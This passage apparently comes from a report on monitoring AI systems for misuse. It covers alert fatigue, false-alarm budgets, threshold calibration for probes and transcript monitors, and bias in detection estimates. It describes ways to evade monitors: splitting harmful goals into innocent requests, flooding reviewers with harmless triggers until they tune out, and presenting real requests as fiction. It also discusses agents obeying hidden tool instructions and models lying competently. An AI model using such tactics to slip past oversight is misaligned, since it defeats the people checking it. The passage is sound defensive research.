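False alarms and benign triggers have different remedies. Better detection can remove false alarms, but it doesn't remove benign triggers and may even increase them. A developer can retrain a cyberattack probe that flags a recipe. But if the probe flags a security professional testing their own company's network, it has correctly recognised an attack, and only information about the user can show that the request is harmless.

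Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured these categories at an American supercomputing centre, where one network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. From December 2020 to July 2022, at least 49% of its alerts were benign triggers, 27% came from failed attacks and 0.01% from successful ones. The researchers could not explain the other 24%, even with help from the centre's analysts.

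Even the 0.01% figure overstates how common real attacks were, because 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts it represents came from a single break-in. There were three successful attacks among the 14.4 million alerts.

The security team had nine members. Even if all nine had worked every day, each would have had at most 11 seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift, so they can't have examined every alert separately. (From 2020, the centre also blocked some suspicious sources automatically.) But the volume did not obviously cause the team to miss attacks. Of the 11 known successful attacks over the whole four years, the monitor raised relevant alerts for seven, and the team detected all seven through it. The other four were discovered through the owners of the affected accounts or through other tools.

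This is weak evidence against alert fatigue, because the list includes only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. If analysts overlooked an alert and nobody found the attack later, it would be missing from the list. Analysts have certainly ignored good alerts. In 2013, a new detection tool at the retailer Target raised an alarm about the software that attackers were using to steal customers' card details. A security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to another in Minneapolis, which took no action.

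The review *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) found little field evidence on how alert volume affects analysts' decisions. It defines alert fatigue partly by the share of alerts that nobody investigates and by how far analysts' accuracy falls during a shift, both of which an operator can measure. It cites analysts' own impressions and reports from practitioners as evidence that accuracy falls. Few of its 87 core studies tested a method in a working security centre.

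*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tested 12 employees of one such centre on real alarms from their own workplace. They judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. The study did not vary the number of alarms, so it can't show that fatigue caused the errors. The errors suggest that even reviewers who know the system well would miss some of the bad cases a monitor sends them.

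### When another monitor lowers total detection

Let D be the monitors' combined detection rate, and R the share of the flagged bad conversations that reviewers recognise. The share that the whole system catches is D × R. Adding a monitor under the any-monitor rule raises D, but it also sends reviewers more false alerts, which may lower R. If the new monitor changes D₁ to D₂ and R₁ to R₂, it helps only if

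R₂ / R₁ > D₁ / D₂

The simplest case is a team that can read only 100 alerts a day. Suppose each monitor detects 80% of bad conversations at a false positive rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower than in the running example. One monitor produces about 100 false alerts a day, so the team can read nearly everything and find about eight of the ten bad conversations. Adding a second independent monitor for the same behaviour increases the bad conversations flagged to 9.6 on average, but doubles the false alerts to about 200. If the team reads half of the alerts at random, it finds only about 4.8 of the bad conversations.

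The team can easily avoid that loss by reading the alerts with the highest scores first, which has the same effect as raising the thresholds until the team can read them all. Fatigue is harder to solve because it affects alerts that people do read.

Now suppose the team has time to read every alert, and reviewers recognise 90% of the bad conversations they see when there are 100 alerts a day. The table shows what happens if each additional 100 alerts a day lowers this share by a tenth or a fifth of its previous value. Both rates are invented because nobody has measured the real one.

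| Monitors for the same behaviour | False alerts a day | Bad conversations flagged, of 10 | Caught if recognition falls by a tenth | Caught if recognition falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 200 | 9.6 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 300 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 400 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 4.6 |

If the extra alerts lower reviewers' recognition by a fifth, the second monitor flags 1.6 more bad conversations a day, but reviewers catch 0.3 fewer. If recognition falls by a tenth, the second monitor helps, but the third undoes the gain. Each new monitor for the same behaviour has less left to find, so less fatigue is enough to make it harmful. The second is worthwhile if recognition drops by less than 17%, but the third is worthwhile only if the drop is less than about 3%.

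If monitors detect different harms, more of them can be added before reviewers start catching fewer bad conversations. Suppose again that the ten bad conversations are spread evenly over 20 harms, each visible to only one monitor, and that recognition falls by a tenth for every 100 alerts. Each monitor up to the ninth then increases the number of bad conversations reviewers catch. The tenth makes no difference, and every later one lowers the total. Reviewers would catch about 1.4 bad conversations a day with ten monitors and about 1.0 with all 20, even though the 20 monitors flag twice as many.

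The model also changes how an operator should choose a false-alarm budget. For a single monitor in the running example, with its bell curves, raising the budget from 100 to 300 false alerts a day increases the detection rate from 29% to 40%, and a budget of 500 increases it to 45%. If recognition falls by a tenth for each extra 100 alerts, reviewers would catch 2.6 of the ten bad conversations at 100 alerts, 2.9 at 300 and 2.7 at 500. A team with time for 500 alerts would therefore do better with a budget of about 300.

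Low precision could cause the fatigue that this section has so far attributed to volume. In that case, hiring more reviewers would not solve the problem, because the new ones would see the same mix of almost entirely false alerts and soon do just as badly. Doubling the number of reviewers would solve it if the cause were the number of alerts each person reads. The laboratory results on precision and rarity favour low precision as the cause, as does the finding that clinicians' workload made no difference to how many reminders they accepted. An operator could test this by planting known bad conversations in the queue and separately varying the number of alerts and the share that are real.

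### What has reduced alarms, and whether patients were harmed

Besides confirming an alarm with a second sensor, hospitals have mostly tried to reduce alarms by changing the limits that trigger them, adding short delays and silencing alarms that need no response.

Standard limits can produce far too many alarms for an unusual patient. Drew and colleagues describe one with a persistent irregular heartbeat whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, just above the hospital's limit of 130. Nobody adjusted the settings, and the monitor raised over 30,000 alarms about the heart rate and the irregular rhythm in six days. Raising the limit to 150 and turning the rhythm alarm into a silent message would have prevented most of the audible alarms. In studies that Johansson and colleagues cite, adjusting limits and preparing the skin properly for electrodes reduced heart-related alarms by 9%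 to 50%.

Short delays could remove more, because many alarms end by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* found that the most common oxygen alarms were lower-priority ones that stopped without anyone silencing them. One analysis cited by Drew and colleagues estimated that waiting 15 seconds instead of 5 could prevent 70% of alarms, but it used recorded data, so it could not show how the longer delay would have affected patients.

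The right delay depends on how quickly the danger develops. Drew and colleagues examined 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm. Only 25 of the episodes lasted at least ten seconds, and 12 lasted at least 30 seconds. All 12 were life-threatening. A ten-second delay would have removed 85% of the alarms and kept those 12, though each would have sounded ten seconds later. A 30-second delay would have removed 93%, but staff would have lost half a minute during a cardiac arrest, and Drew and colleagues considered that delay too extreme.

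Drew and colleagues' hospital also silenced an alarm for a slower abnormal rhythm. About 95% of these alarms were false, and the correct ones were what security analysts call benign triggers, because the rhythm needs no treatment. The researchers expected the change to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

These figures count alarms, and several are estimates of what a change would have done, so none of them shows whether patients were harmed. When they published, Drew and colleagues were completing a randomised trial to test whether a 20-second delay and a lower oxygen limit would reduce alarms without harming patients. A hospital that changes its settings and sees no harm for a month has learned little. The 12 life-threatening episodes happened to six patients among 461. If a new delay harmed one such patient in ten, the hospital would see about one case every seven weeks, which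 staff could easily mistake for bad luck.

A higher acceptance rate after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists dismissed 93% of drug alerts before it removed the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The share would have fallen even if the pharmacists had behaved as before, because the hospital had removed alerts they would have dismissed. To show that people had become more attentive, a study would have to compare their responses to the same kind of relevant alert before and after the change.

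Security teams often filter or rank alerts after the tools have raised them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) argues for writing more specific detection rules instead. Another approach is to combine weak signals. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) tested a model that combines the results of other detectors at a company with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 attacks in the data with only two false positives, though these were attacks the company already knew about.

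Changing a limit corresponds to changing the threshold on an internal-state monitor, and loses detections in the same way. Silencing alerts that nobody needs avoids this loss. For example, if a deception probe mostly flags fiction and the operator does not care about lies in fiction, the operator can drop those alerts. The operator must still recognise fiction reliably, since an attacker might present a real request as a story.

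### From nurses and analysts to transcript reviewers

People can read only so many transcripts, regardless of how false alarms affect them. Low precision probably affects transcript reviewers as it did the laboratory participants, because they would also see one alert after another turn out to be nothing. The size of the effect is much less certain, because reading a conversation for five minutes is very different from glancing at an image, and a written explanation of why the monitor fired might keep reviewers attentive for longer.

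Repeated alerts are likely to be a problem. One conversation can set off many alerts, and a security professional may set off the same one every day. A reviewer who has dismissed several will probably dismiss the next. Grouping alerts by conversation and by user would help, but ignoring users with a harmless record would be risky, because in seven of the 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing centre, the attacker got in through an existing user's account.

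Benign triggers may be even harder for an AI company to handle than for a security team. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed said they had to know an organisation well to tell a harmless event from an attack. Those who worked for outside customers often lacked that knowledge because they saw only what the customer chose to share. They also tended to report too much, partly out of fear of missing something. An AI company that reviews its customers' conversations is in a similar position. When its reviewers are unsure, they may escalate harmless cases rather than ignore real ones, which would pass the false alarms on to the next stage of review.

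Response times measured in hospitals apply poorly to transcript review. A nurse has to leave another task and walk to a room, while a transcript can wait in a queue. A ten-minute delay makes little difference if the model has already finished its answer, but it could matter a great deal if an agent is still working and the alert is supposed to stop it. The noise of hospital alarms, which interrupts staff and wakes patients, has no real counterpart in transcript review.

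Short delays would not work the same way either. They succeed in hospitals because a patient's oxygen level often recovers or a loose sensor settles, leaving nothing to report. If a model lies, there is still a lie to report even if its next ten answers are honest. Waiting for more of the conversation can help a monitor distinguish a brief spike in its score from lasting evidence, but it can also hide misconduct that takes only one step.

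Fatigue could be worse for transcript reviewers than for nurses for two reasons. When a nurse ignores a real alarm, the patient usually gets visibly worse, which reveals the mistake. A reviewer who dismisses an alert about a competent deception may never find out, and may take the absence of visible harm as proof that the alerts are worthless. Transcript reviewers may also face opponents who want them to stop paying attention. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts suppress whole categories of alerts or skim them by severity, which leaves blind spots for skilled attackers to exploit. An attacker who knew what triggered a company's monitors could send thousands of harmless requests that set them off, wait until reviewers had learned to dismiss that kind of alert, and then send the harmful request.

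## Can thresholds be set with few true positives?

An operator doesn't need any known bad conversations to find the threshold that keeps false alerts to a number reviewers can handle, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless conversations. But the operator can't estimate the detection rate from harmless traffic. With no other data, they could keep false alerts to 100 a day and not know whether the monitor detects nine in ten bad conversations or none.

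### Choosing a threshold from ranked scores

The operator first chooses the unit that can raise an alarm, such as a conversation, then collects harmless examples that were not used to train the monitor. A conversation may produce many scores, but the operator keeps only the highest, because it determines whether the conversation raises an alarm. The operator then ranks these scores, picks one as the threshold, and alerts on anything that scores above it.

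Setting a threshold at the score that 5% of a sample exceeds does not reliably keep the false positive rate within 5%, because a random sample gives a threshold that is slightly too low about as often as one that is slightly too high. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tried this method on 1,000 simulated datasets, and the actual rate stayed within 5% in only about half of them. Cross-validation, which averages the result over several splits of the data, did no better.

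Their solution is to move up the ranking until the chance of a threshold that is too low is acceptably small. Call the target false positive rate a and the acceptable chance of failure d. The strictest threshold that a sample can supply is its highest score. Now let s be the score that exactly a share a of all harmless traffic exceeds. The highest score in the sample is too low only if every unit in the sample scored below s. Each unit does so with probability 1 − a, so m independent units all do so with probability (1 − a)ᵐ. This has to be at most d, which gives the minimum sample:

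m ≥ log(d) / log(1 − a)

The table uses a 5% chance of failure. For small rates, the minimum is close to 3/a.

| Target false positive rate | False alerts a day, from a million conversations | Harmless units needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 30,000 |
| 0.0005% | 5 | about 600,000 |

The formula does not include the number of known bad cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that it also sets no minimum number of examples for training the monitor. Better training data would reduce misses, as Tong and colleagues note, but the limit on false alarms holds even for a poorly trained monitor.

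The minimum sample gives a very cautious threshold. On average, the share of harmless traffic that exceeds the highest of m scores is 1/(m + 1), about a third of the target. For a target of 100 false alerts a day, the operator would get about 33. Under the bell-curve assumption, the monitor in the running example would detect about 21% of bad conversations at that rate, compared with 29% at the full 100 false alerts a day.

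A larger sample allows a lower threshold. The r-th highest score is too low only if fewer than r scores in the sample exceed s, and the binomial formula gives the probability of that. With a sample of a million harmless conversations, about one day's traffic, the operator could set the threshold at roughly the 84th-highest score. The monitor would then raise about 84 false alerts a day and detect 28% of bad conversations, which recovers nearly all of the loss.

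Some systems have a weaker guarantee. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) describes a detector for groups of AI agents that scout out a network through requests that look harmless one by one. Its threshold was the third-highest of 299 scores, where each score was the maximum from one harmless stream of requests. This limits the false positive rate to 1% on average over possible samples of 299 streams, but any one sample has about a 42% chance of giving a higher rate. Using the highest score would have reduced that chance to 5%. The average may be enough for an operator who recalibrates often, because high and low rates balance out over time.

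Both guarantees assume that the units are independent and come from the same kind of traffic the monitor will face. The service handles thirty thousand conversations in under an hour, but an hour's traffic could easily be unusual. Many conversations from one user on one subject also provide less information than the same number from different users. Spreading the sample over many users and several weeks is safer.

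### Dividing the budget or calibrating the monitors together

Suppose a developer has 20 monitors for different harms and a budget of 100 false alerts a day. If each monitor may raise five, setting each threshold takes at least about 600,000 harmless conversations, and each threshold still has a 5% chance of being too low. To be 95% sure that all 20 are high enough, the developer can reduce that chance to 0.25% (5% divided by 20) for each threshold, which raises the minimum to about 1.2 million conversations.

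Calibrating the monitors together takes much less data. The operator runs all 20 on every conversation in the sample, converts their scores to a common scale and keeps each conversation's highest score. These scores are the output of a single combined monitor that fires whenever any of the 20 would. The combined monitor needs only one threshold, with a target false alarm rate of 0.01%, so 30,000 conversations are enough.

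Joint calibration accounts for correlation between monitors without requiring an estimate of it. Dividing the budget guards against the worst case, in which no two monitors flag the same harmless conversation. This barely reduces detection if the monitors' errors are independent. But if each falsely flagged conversation sets off four monitors on average, twenty monitors with five false alerts each would flag only 25 conversations a day, leaving three-quarters of the budget unused. If the overlap stayed the same at lower thresholds, joint calibration would let each monitor raise about 20 false alerts and detect 17% of its bad cases instead of 11%.

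The method also works for other rules. If a rule requires k monitors to agree, the operator ranks conversations by their k-th highest score instead of their highest, and for fusion, by the fused score. In both cases, the false positive rate matches its target even if the monitors' errors are strongly correlated, though correlation still reduces detection.

The disadvantage of a shared threshold is that one bad monitor can raise it for the rest. If a deception probe gives extreme scores to fiction, those stories could take up most of the 100 false alerts, and the threshold would rise for the other 19 monitors. Dividing the budget prevents this. An operator can also combine the two methods by dividing the budget first, counting how many conversations the whole set flags, and then loosening all the limits in proportion if the total is well below 100. The operator should confirm the final thresholds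 on a fresh sample, since the first one was used to adjust them. For the same reason, the common scale in joint calibration has to come from separate data.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

Harmless conversations are plentiful, but some other alarm units are scarce. A company might run only a few thousand long agent tasks a day. Scores can also be scarce if they come from an AI reviewer that is too expensive to run on 600,000 harmless conversations. An operator who can't collect enough scores can try to estimate how often scores higher than those collected would occur.

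Extreme-value theory is the usual tool. Statisticians used it after the North Sea flood of 1953 to work out how high Dutch dikes should be, from records that contained few floods of that size. The theory works because, for many kinds of data, the amounts by which the largest values exceed a high starting level follow one family of curves, called generalised Pareto distributions, whatever the rest of the data looks like.

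Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, used this to set alarm thresholds. Their method takes about 1,000 scores and chooses a starting level u that 2% of them exceed. It fits a curve to the excesses above u and follows the curve to the score that a share a of cases should exceed:

threshold = u + (σ / γ) × ((a × n / k)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of scores, k is the number above u, σ is the width of the fitted curve, and γ describes how slowly its tail thins out. The method updates the curve as new scores arrive, leaving out those that set off an alarm.

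The threshold depends heavily on γ, which is hard to estimate from a few values. With 1,000 scores, k is only 20, and the estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.2. For a target false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold is 3.3σ above u if γ is −0.2, 5.3σ if it is 0, and 9.4σ if it is 0.2. If the true value is 0, the lowest of these thresholds would give about 760 false alerts a day from a million conversations, and the highest fewer than two. An ordinary sampling error could therefore produce more alerts than reviewers can handle or cause the monitor to miss almost everything it should detect.

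Choosing a different starting level doesn't remove the problem. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) explains that a high level leaves few excesses to fit, while a low one includes ordinary values that don't follow the curve. The method in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2% of scores but requires at least 30 excesses. Its target is 1%, so it has enough scores beyond the threshold that it hardly needs to extrapolate. A target of 0.01% from a sample of that size would be much riskier.

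Siffer and colleagues tested their method on network traffic by trying to detect a type of scan that sends many connection requests. They calibrated it on 1,000 values from one day and ran it on the next day's traffic with a target of 0.01%. It detected 86% of the malicious traffic with a false positive rate of just under 4%. The target and the false positive rate are not directly comparable, because the target applied to 50-millisecond windows and they counted errors by individual connection flows. But an operator who used the target to predict the reviewers' workload would have been badly wrong.

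The method also assumes that scores are independent and that their distribution stays the same, at least after a moving average is subtracted. For language models, the harder problem is that the highest harmless scores may come from a different kind of conversation from the rest. If one harmless conversation in 50,000 is a realistic security exercise, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and a curve fitted to ordinary conversations can't predict the scores of the 20 that arrive each day. Gao avoids extrapolation and sets no threshold if the sample is too small. That seems better for anyone who can wait for more data.

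### Bad conversations in the harmless sample

Nobody can check a million conversations by hand, so a "harmless" sample of real traffic will contain a few harmful ones. If the monitor works, those conversations get high scores, and high scores determine the threshold.

In the running example, this hardly matters for a budget of 100 false alerts. About three of the ten bad conversations in a day's sample would score in the top 100, which would raise the threshold very slightly. It matters more for a monitor with a budget of five. A minimum sample of 600,000 conversations would contain about six bad ones, and if the monitor detects their kind of harm, there is roughly a 30% chance that one of them has the highest score and becomes the threshold.

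The effect is much larger when the behaviour is more common than the target false positive rate. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is bad, and the operator sets the threshold at the score that 100 conversations in a million exceed. About 96 of those 100 would be bad, so the monitor would detect only 10% of bad conversations. A threshold that allowed 100 false alerts per million would have detected 29%. Because nearly every alert would be correct, reviewers could easily overlook the 900 bad conversations a day that the monitor misses.

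Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured this loss on image collections to which they had added outliers. The table gives the average over six collections when 3% of the calibration images were outliers and the target false positive rate was 1%.

| How the sample was cleaned | Actual false positive rate | Detection, compared with no cleaning |
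|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.5% | 1.0 times |
| Removing the highest-scoring 3% unchecked | 2.7% | 2.8 times |
| Checking the top 50 and removing only outliers | 1.0% | 1.5 times |
| Perfect cleaning | 1.0% | 1.5 times |

Removing the top scores without checking them seems to improve detection the most, but only by exceeding the false-alarm limit. It discards harmless images that happen to score high, which are needed to determine how strict the threshold must be. Checking 50 randomly chosen images and using only the harmless ones failed completely because the sample was too small for a 1% target.

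In the running example, the operator could read the 100 highest-scoring conversations in a day's sample, which would take about eight hours, and remove only the bad ones. This would also give the operator a few real positives. It works only if reviewers can recognise the bad cases, which is doubtful when the deception is competent.

### Gao's four tests

Gao's October 2026 study applied this kind of calibration to probes in four settings. In the first, the monitor looked for high-stakes requests in the data McKenzie and colleagues used. In the second, it predicted whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, before the model wrote anything. The third was AgentDojo, where the monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out hidden instructions. In the fourth, it predicted whether an agent would fail at a task in a web program for managing customer records.

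Gao set each threshold on harmless cases, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, then tested the monitor on separate cases. For refusals and failed tasks, "harmless" means the model did not refuse or fail. The table shows the monitors that combined activations with text.

| Setting | Harmless cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% target: false positives, detected | 10% target: false positives, detected |
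|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.96 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.93 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| Hidden instructions | 100 | 0.80 | 0%, 3% | 20%, 58% |
| Failed web tasks | 23 | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao decided in advance that a useful alarm should detect at least 80% of bad cases at both targets. None of the alarms did, for different reasons.

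The fourth setting had only 23 harmless cases, fewer than the 29 required for a 10% target, so Gao's procedure set the threshold to infinity and the monitor never fired. Gao did not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

A small sample probably also limited the monitor for high-stakes requests. With only 69 harmless cases, the threshold had to be set at the highest score to meet the 5% target, and on average 1.4% of harmless cases exceed the highest of 69 scores. A few hundred more harmless cases would have allowed a lower threshold and probably more detections. The refusal monitor had 372 cases and could use the 12th-highest score as its threshold, but it missed 28% of refusals. More harmless cases would help it little, because many refusals score no higher than ordinary requests.

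On AgentDojo, the thresholds produced more false alarms on the test cases than intended. For the 10% target, Gao used the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. About 5% of harmless test cases should have exceeded it, but 14 of 75 did with the main activation probe, and 15 of 75 with the combined monitor. Gao calculated that the chance of 14 or more would be less than 1 in 500 if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The two sets used different user tasks, which may be enough to explain the mismatch. The 95% confidence accounts only for chance variation in sampling, not for differences between the two sets.

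The probe that detected none of the 38 bad cases at the 5% target was a secondary one, which averaged activations over the whole request. It had the best AUROC for ranking single attempts, so choosing by AUROC would have favored it over the main probe, which read only the last token and detected two of the 38.

Some of Gao's results depend heavily on the alarm unit. In the main AgentDojo analysis, a case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. When Gao used only the first attempt, a monitor that read only text detected 36% of bad cases at the 5% target, compared with 5% in the main analysis. At the 10% target, its detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% depending on which attempt Gao used. These figures are very unstable because there were so few cases, and a detection rate from a test that retries each task ten times may not hold for agents that run once.

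The false positive rate also differed greatly between applications. At the 5% target, the text monitor's rate was 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks in the chat program Slack, which produced both of its false alarms. An operator who needs to limit false alarms for a particular group, such as security professionals, has to calibrate on enough harmless cases from that group.

Probes can still improve detection. At the study's 5% target, adding activations to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes requests and from 61% to 72% for refusals. But none of the four settings had nearly enough data to test a target of 0.01%, and detection at that level would presumably be much worse.

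### Monitors that cannot meet the budget

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, also start from a false-alarm budget that depends on how much people can review. They tested monitors on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work, and the monitors read the transcripts rather than activations. Some harmful transcripts show a user splitting a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and others show the agent following instructions hidden in a tool's output. Most monitors were language models that gave each message a suspicion rating from 1 to 10, usually averaged over five tries.

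Monitors were allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts, and several could not meet this limit at any threshold. One monitor that judged the whole conversation gave the maximum rating to 63% of the harmless transcripts in the hidden-instruction test, so any threshold that flags something must flag at least 63% of them. These transcripts contained hidden instructions that the agent had ignored. A version of this monitor that judged only the agent's current action detected 99.7% of the attacks while staying within the limit.

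A good AUROC does not rule out this problem. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.91 on the split-up requests but gave 15% of the harmless transcripts the maximum rating, so it had no usable threshold either. Coarse ratings can also force a much stricter threshold than the operator wants. The researchers collected only one whole-number rating per message from Claude Haiku 4.5. A threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, exceeding the budget, so they had to use 10. At that threshold, the monitor flagged no harmless transcripts but detected only 55% of the split-up attacks, while most other models detected over 90% with the same instructions.

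With a false-alert budget of 2%, five of the six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold on Gemma 4, the model that Pramod and colleagues tested most fully. A budget of 100 false alerts in a million is 200 times stricter. Probes are less likely to have this problem because they give finer scores than a ten-point scale, as long as the system stores the raw score and not a probability rounded to 1.00. The AI reviewer in a cascade is more likely to have it. If the reviewer may wrongly flag only 0.2% of the cases it receives, it can give the top rating to at most one harmless case in 500.

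An operator can check for coarse scores without any labelled cases by counting the distinct values a monitor produces. In one test, a wrong setting made a model reach its output limit before it gave a rating. The AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.50, and the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, a drop that would have revealed the fault.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless examples are used. The benchmark includes transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it would have done something harmful, and any alarm on them counts as false. Monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts on most models. A threshold calibrated without refusals would therefore be too low for a service where the agent often refuses.

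### What artificial bad cases are good for

Since the threshold comes from harmless traffic, artificial bad conversations are most useful after it is set. Before relying on the monitor, the operator can run them through it and see how many exceed the threshold. If almost none do, the monitor is probably useless at that false-alarm budget. The conversations can also help the operator choose between monitors or combining rules, as long as every candidate has the same budget.

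A monitor's failure on artificial cases is much stronger evidence than its success. The people or models that write these cases tend to produce clear examples of harms that someone has already thought of, and a monitor that misses those will probably miss subtler ones. Pramod and colleagues expect benchmark results to overestimate real safety because real attackers can be more inventive, and they do not claim that a good score shows resistance to deliberate evasion.

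Artificial cases can also differ from real ones in style. If a language model wrote all the bad examples and people wrote the harmless ones, a monitor could do well just by recognising machine-written text. In the misuse benchmark, one Gemma model wrote the agent's side of both the harmful and the harmless transcripts, so a monitor can't separate them that way. The researchers also repeated the main tests with monitors from other model families, in case Gemma was unusually good at judging its own writing.

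Operators should not set the threshold to catch a fixed share of artificial cases, such as 90%. Doing so puts no limit on false alerts, and the 90% might not hold for real misconduct. Relying on a handful of real cases can also mislead. An operator with five known attacks might lower the threshold until it catches the hardest one to detect, making the reviewers' workload depend on a single unusual conversation. If the operator uses bad cases to choose a monitor or adjust a threshold, they should then check the false positive rate on a fresh harmless sample.

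Artificial harmless conversations are a poor substitute for real traffic when calibrating thresholds. The GAVEL rules, for instance, raised more false alarms on one public dataset of ordinary conversations than on the artificial ones written to test them. A developer who already runs a service has little reason to use artificial conversations. Before launch there may be no alternative, and the first threshold is then a guess that the operator should replace within days.

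### When to recalibrate

The operator needs a new threshold if the monitor, the model or the kind of traffic changes. An update to the model changes its activations, so the same probe may give different scores to the same conversation. Gao cites research by Duan on activation monitors that become outdated in this way. Retraining a probe also requires a new threshold.

Changes in traffic are harder to notice. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) examines programs that look for flaws in automation scripts. One detector's false positive rate rose from 9.5% on the main benchmark to 14.9% on older scripts from real projects. Based on the benchmark, the researchers expected 78% of its alerts to be correct, but 72% were.

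When misconduct is rare, nearly every alert is false, so the operator can track the false positive rate without labelling anything. If the threshold is expected to give 100 alerts a day and the monitor raises 200 a day for a week, the rate has probably doubled. But the extra alerts could come from an attack, so somebody should read a sample of them before raising the threshold.

Thresholds that adjust themselves call for caution. If a system always flags the top 0.01% of recent conversations, a wave of attacks will raise the threshold, and some of the attacks will go unflagged. The spacecraft method limits each change to 5%, which would slow this down but wouldn't stop a patient attacker. Siffer and colleagues had the opposite problem when they ran their method on magnetic-field measurements. The upper threshold stayed high after the pattern of peaks had changed, because the method retained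 the old peaks. They suggest keeping only the most recent ones.

Recalibrating often also gives more chances to draw an unlucky sample. If each calibration has a 5% chance of failure, an operator who sets a new threshold from new data every day should expect the true rate to exceed the target on about 18 days a year. With a large sample, the excess on most of those days would be small enough for reviewers to handle.

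A fall in alerts is easier to ignore than a rise because reviewers are unlikely to complain about it. The traffic may have become more ordinary, or a model update may have lowered every score, including those of bad conversations. In both cases, recalibrating on harmless traffic would bring the number of alerts back to 100, even if the probe no longer detected anything. After each update, the operator should therefore also run the stored bad conversations, real and artificial, through the new model and check that they still score above the new threshold.

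## How can missed detections be estimated?

Running stored bad conversations through a monitor shows whether it still detects known cases. Its real detection rate also depends on cases nobody has found, and reading alerts can't reveal those.

In 100 days, the monitor in the running example flags 800 bad conversations and misses 200. If people read only the alerts, they know about only the bad conversations it flagged, so it seems to detect 100%. Suppose users then complain about ten of the 200 missed conversations. The apparent detection rate is now 800 out of 810, or 99%. If the monitor flagged only 400 of the 1,000 bad conversations and users still complained about one in 20 of those it missed, the apparent rate would fall only to 93%.

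Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Diagnostic accuracy studies then overestimate sensitivity, the medical term for the detection rate, because they find too few of the patients whom the screening test missed. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a review of 112 diagnostic studies published between 1978 and 1993 found that fewer than half had corrected for this bias.

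A weaker check on the negatives doesn't fully solve the problem. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a lung scan for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no sign of a clot during follow-up. An operator does much the same by assuming that an unflagged conversation was harmless because no harm was discovered. This is a poor assumption for deception, since a successful lie may never be discovered.

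### Correcting for unchecked conversations

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It requires somebody to check at least some of the negatives. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the method takes the share of checked cases that have the condition and applies it to the unchecked cases with the same test result. Let A be the number of alerts and U the number of unflagged conversations. If a is the share of checked alerts that are bad, and u is the share of checked unflagged conversations that are bad, then

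detection rate = (A × a) / (A × a + U × u)

The difficulty is estimating u, which is about 1 in 495,000 in the running example. Suppose the operator checks a random 10,000 of a day's 990,000 unflagged conversations. There is a 98% chance that the sample contains no bad conversation, and the formula then gives a detection rate of 100%. If the sample contains one, the formula counts it as 99 missed conversations and gives a detection rate of 7%. The true rate is 80%, and no likely sample of this size would give an estimate near it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the same warning, based on simulations, about studies with few missed cases.

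The correction also assumes that whether a conversation is checked depends only on the monitor's result. If the operator checks unflagged conversations because users complained about them, u will be much too high for the unflagged conversations that weren't checked. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* notes that when other information about a patient influences who gets the definitive test, even the predictive values (the chance of disease after a positive or negative result) can be wrong.

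### What a few known cases can show

Suppose the operator has ten bad conversations that are a fair sample of all bad ones, and the monitor detects eight. The best estimate of its detection rate is 80%, but a much better or worse monitor could have produced the same result. The exact 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%. It excludes any detection rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of eight or more detections, or less than a 2.5% chance of eight or fewer.

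| Detected | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 40 of 50 | 66% to 90% |
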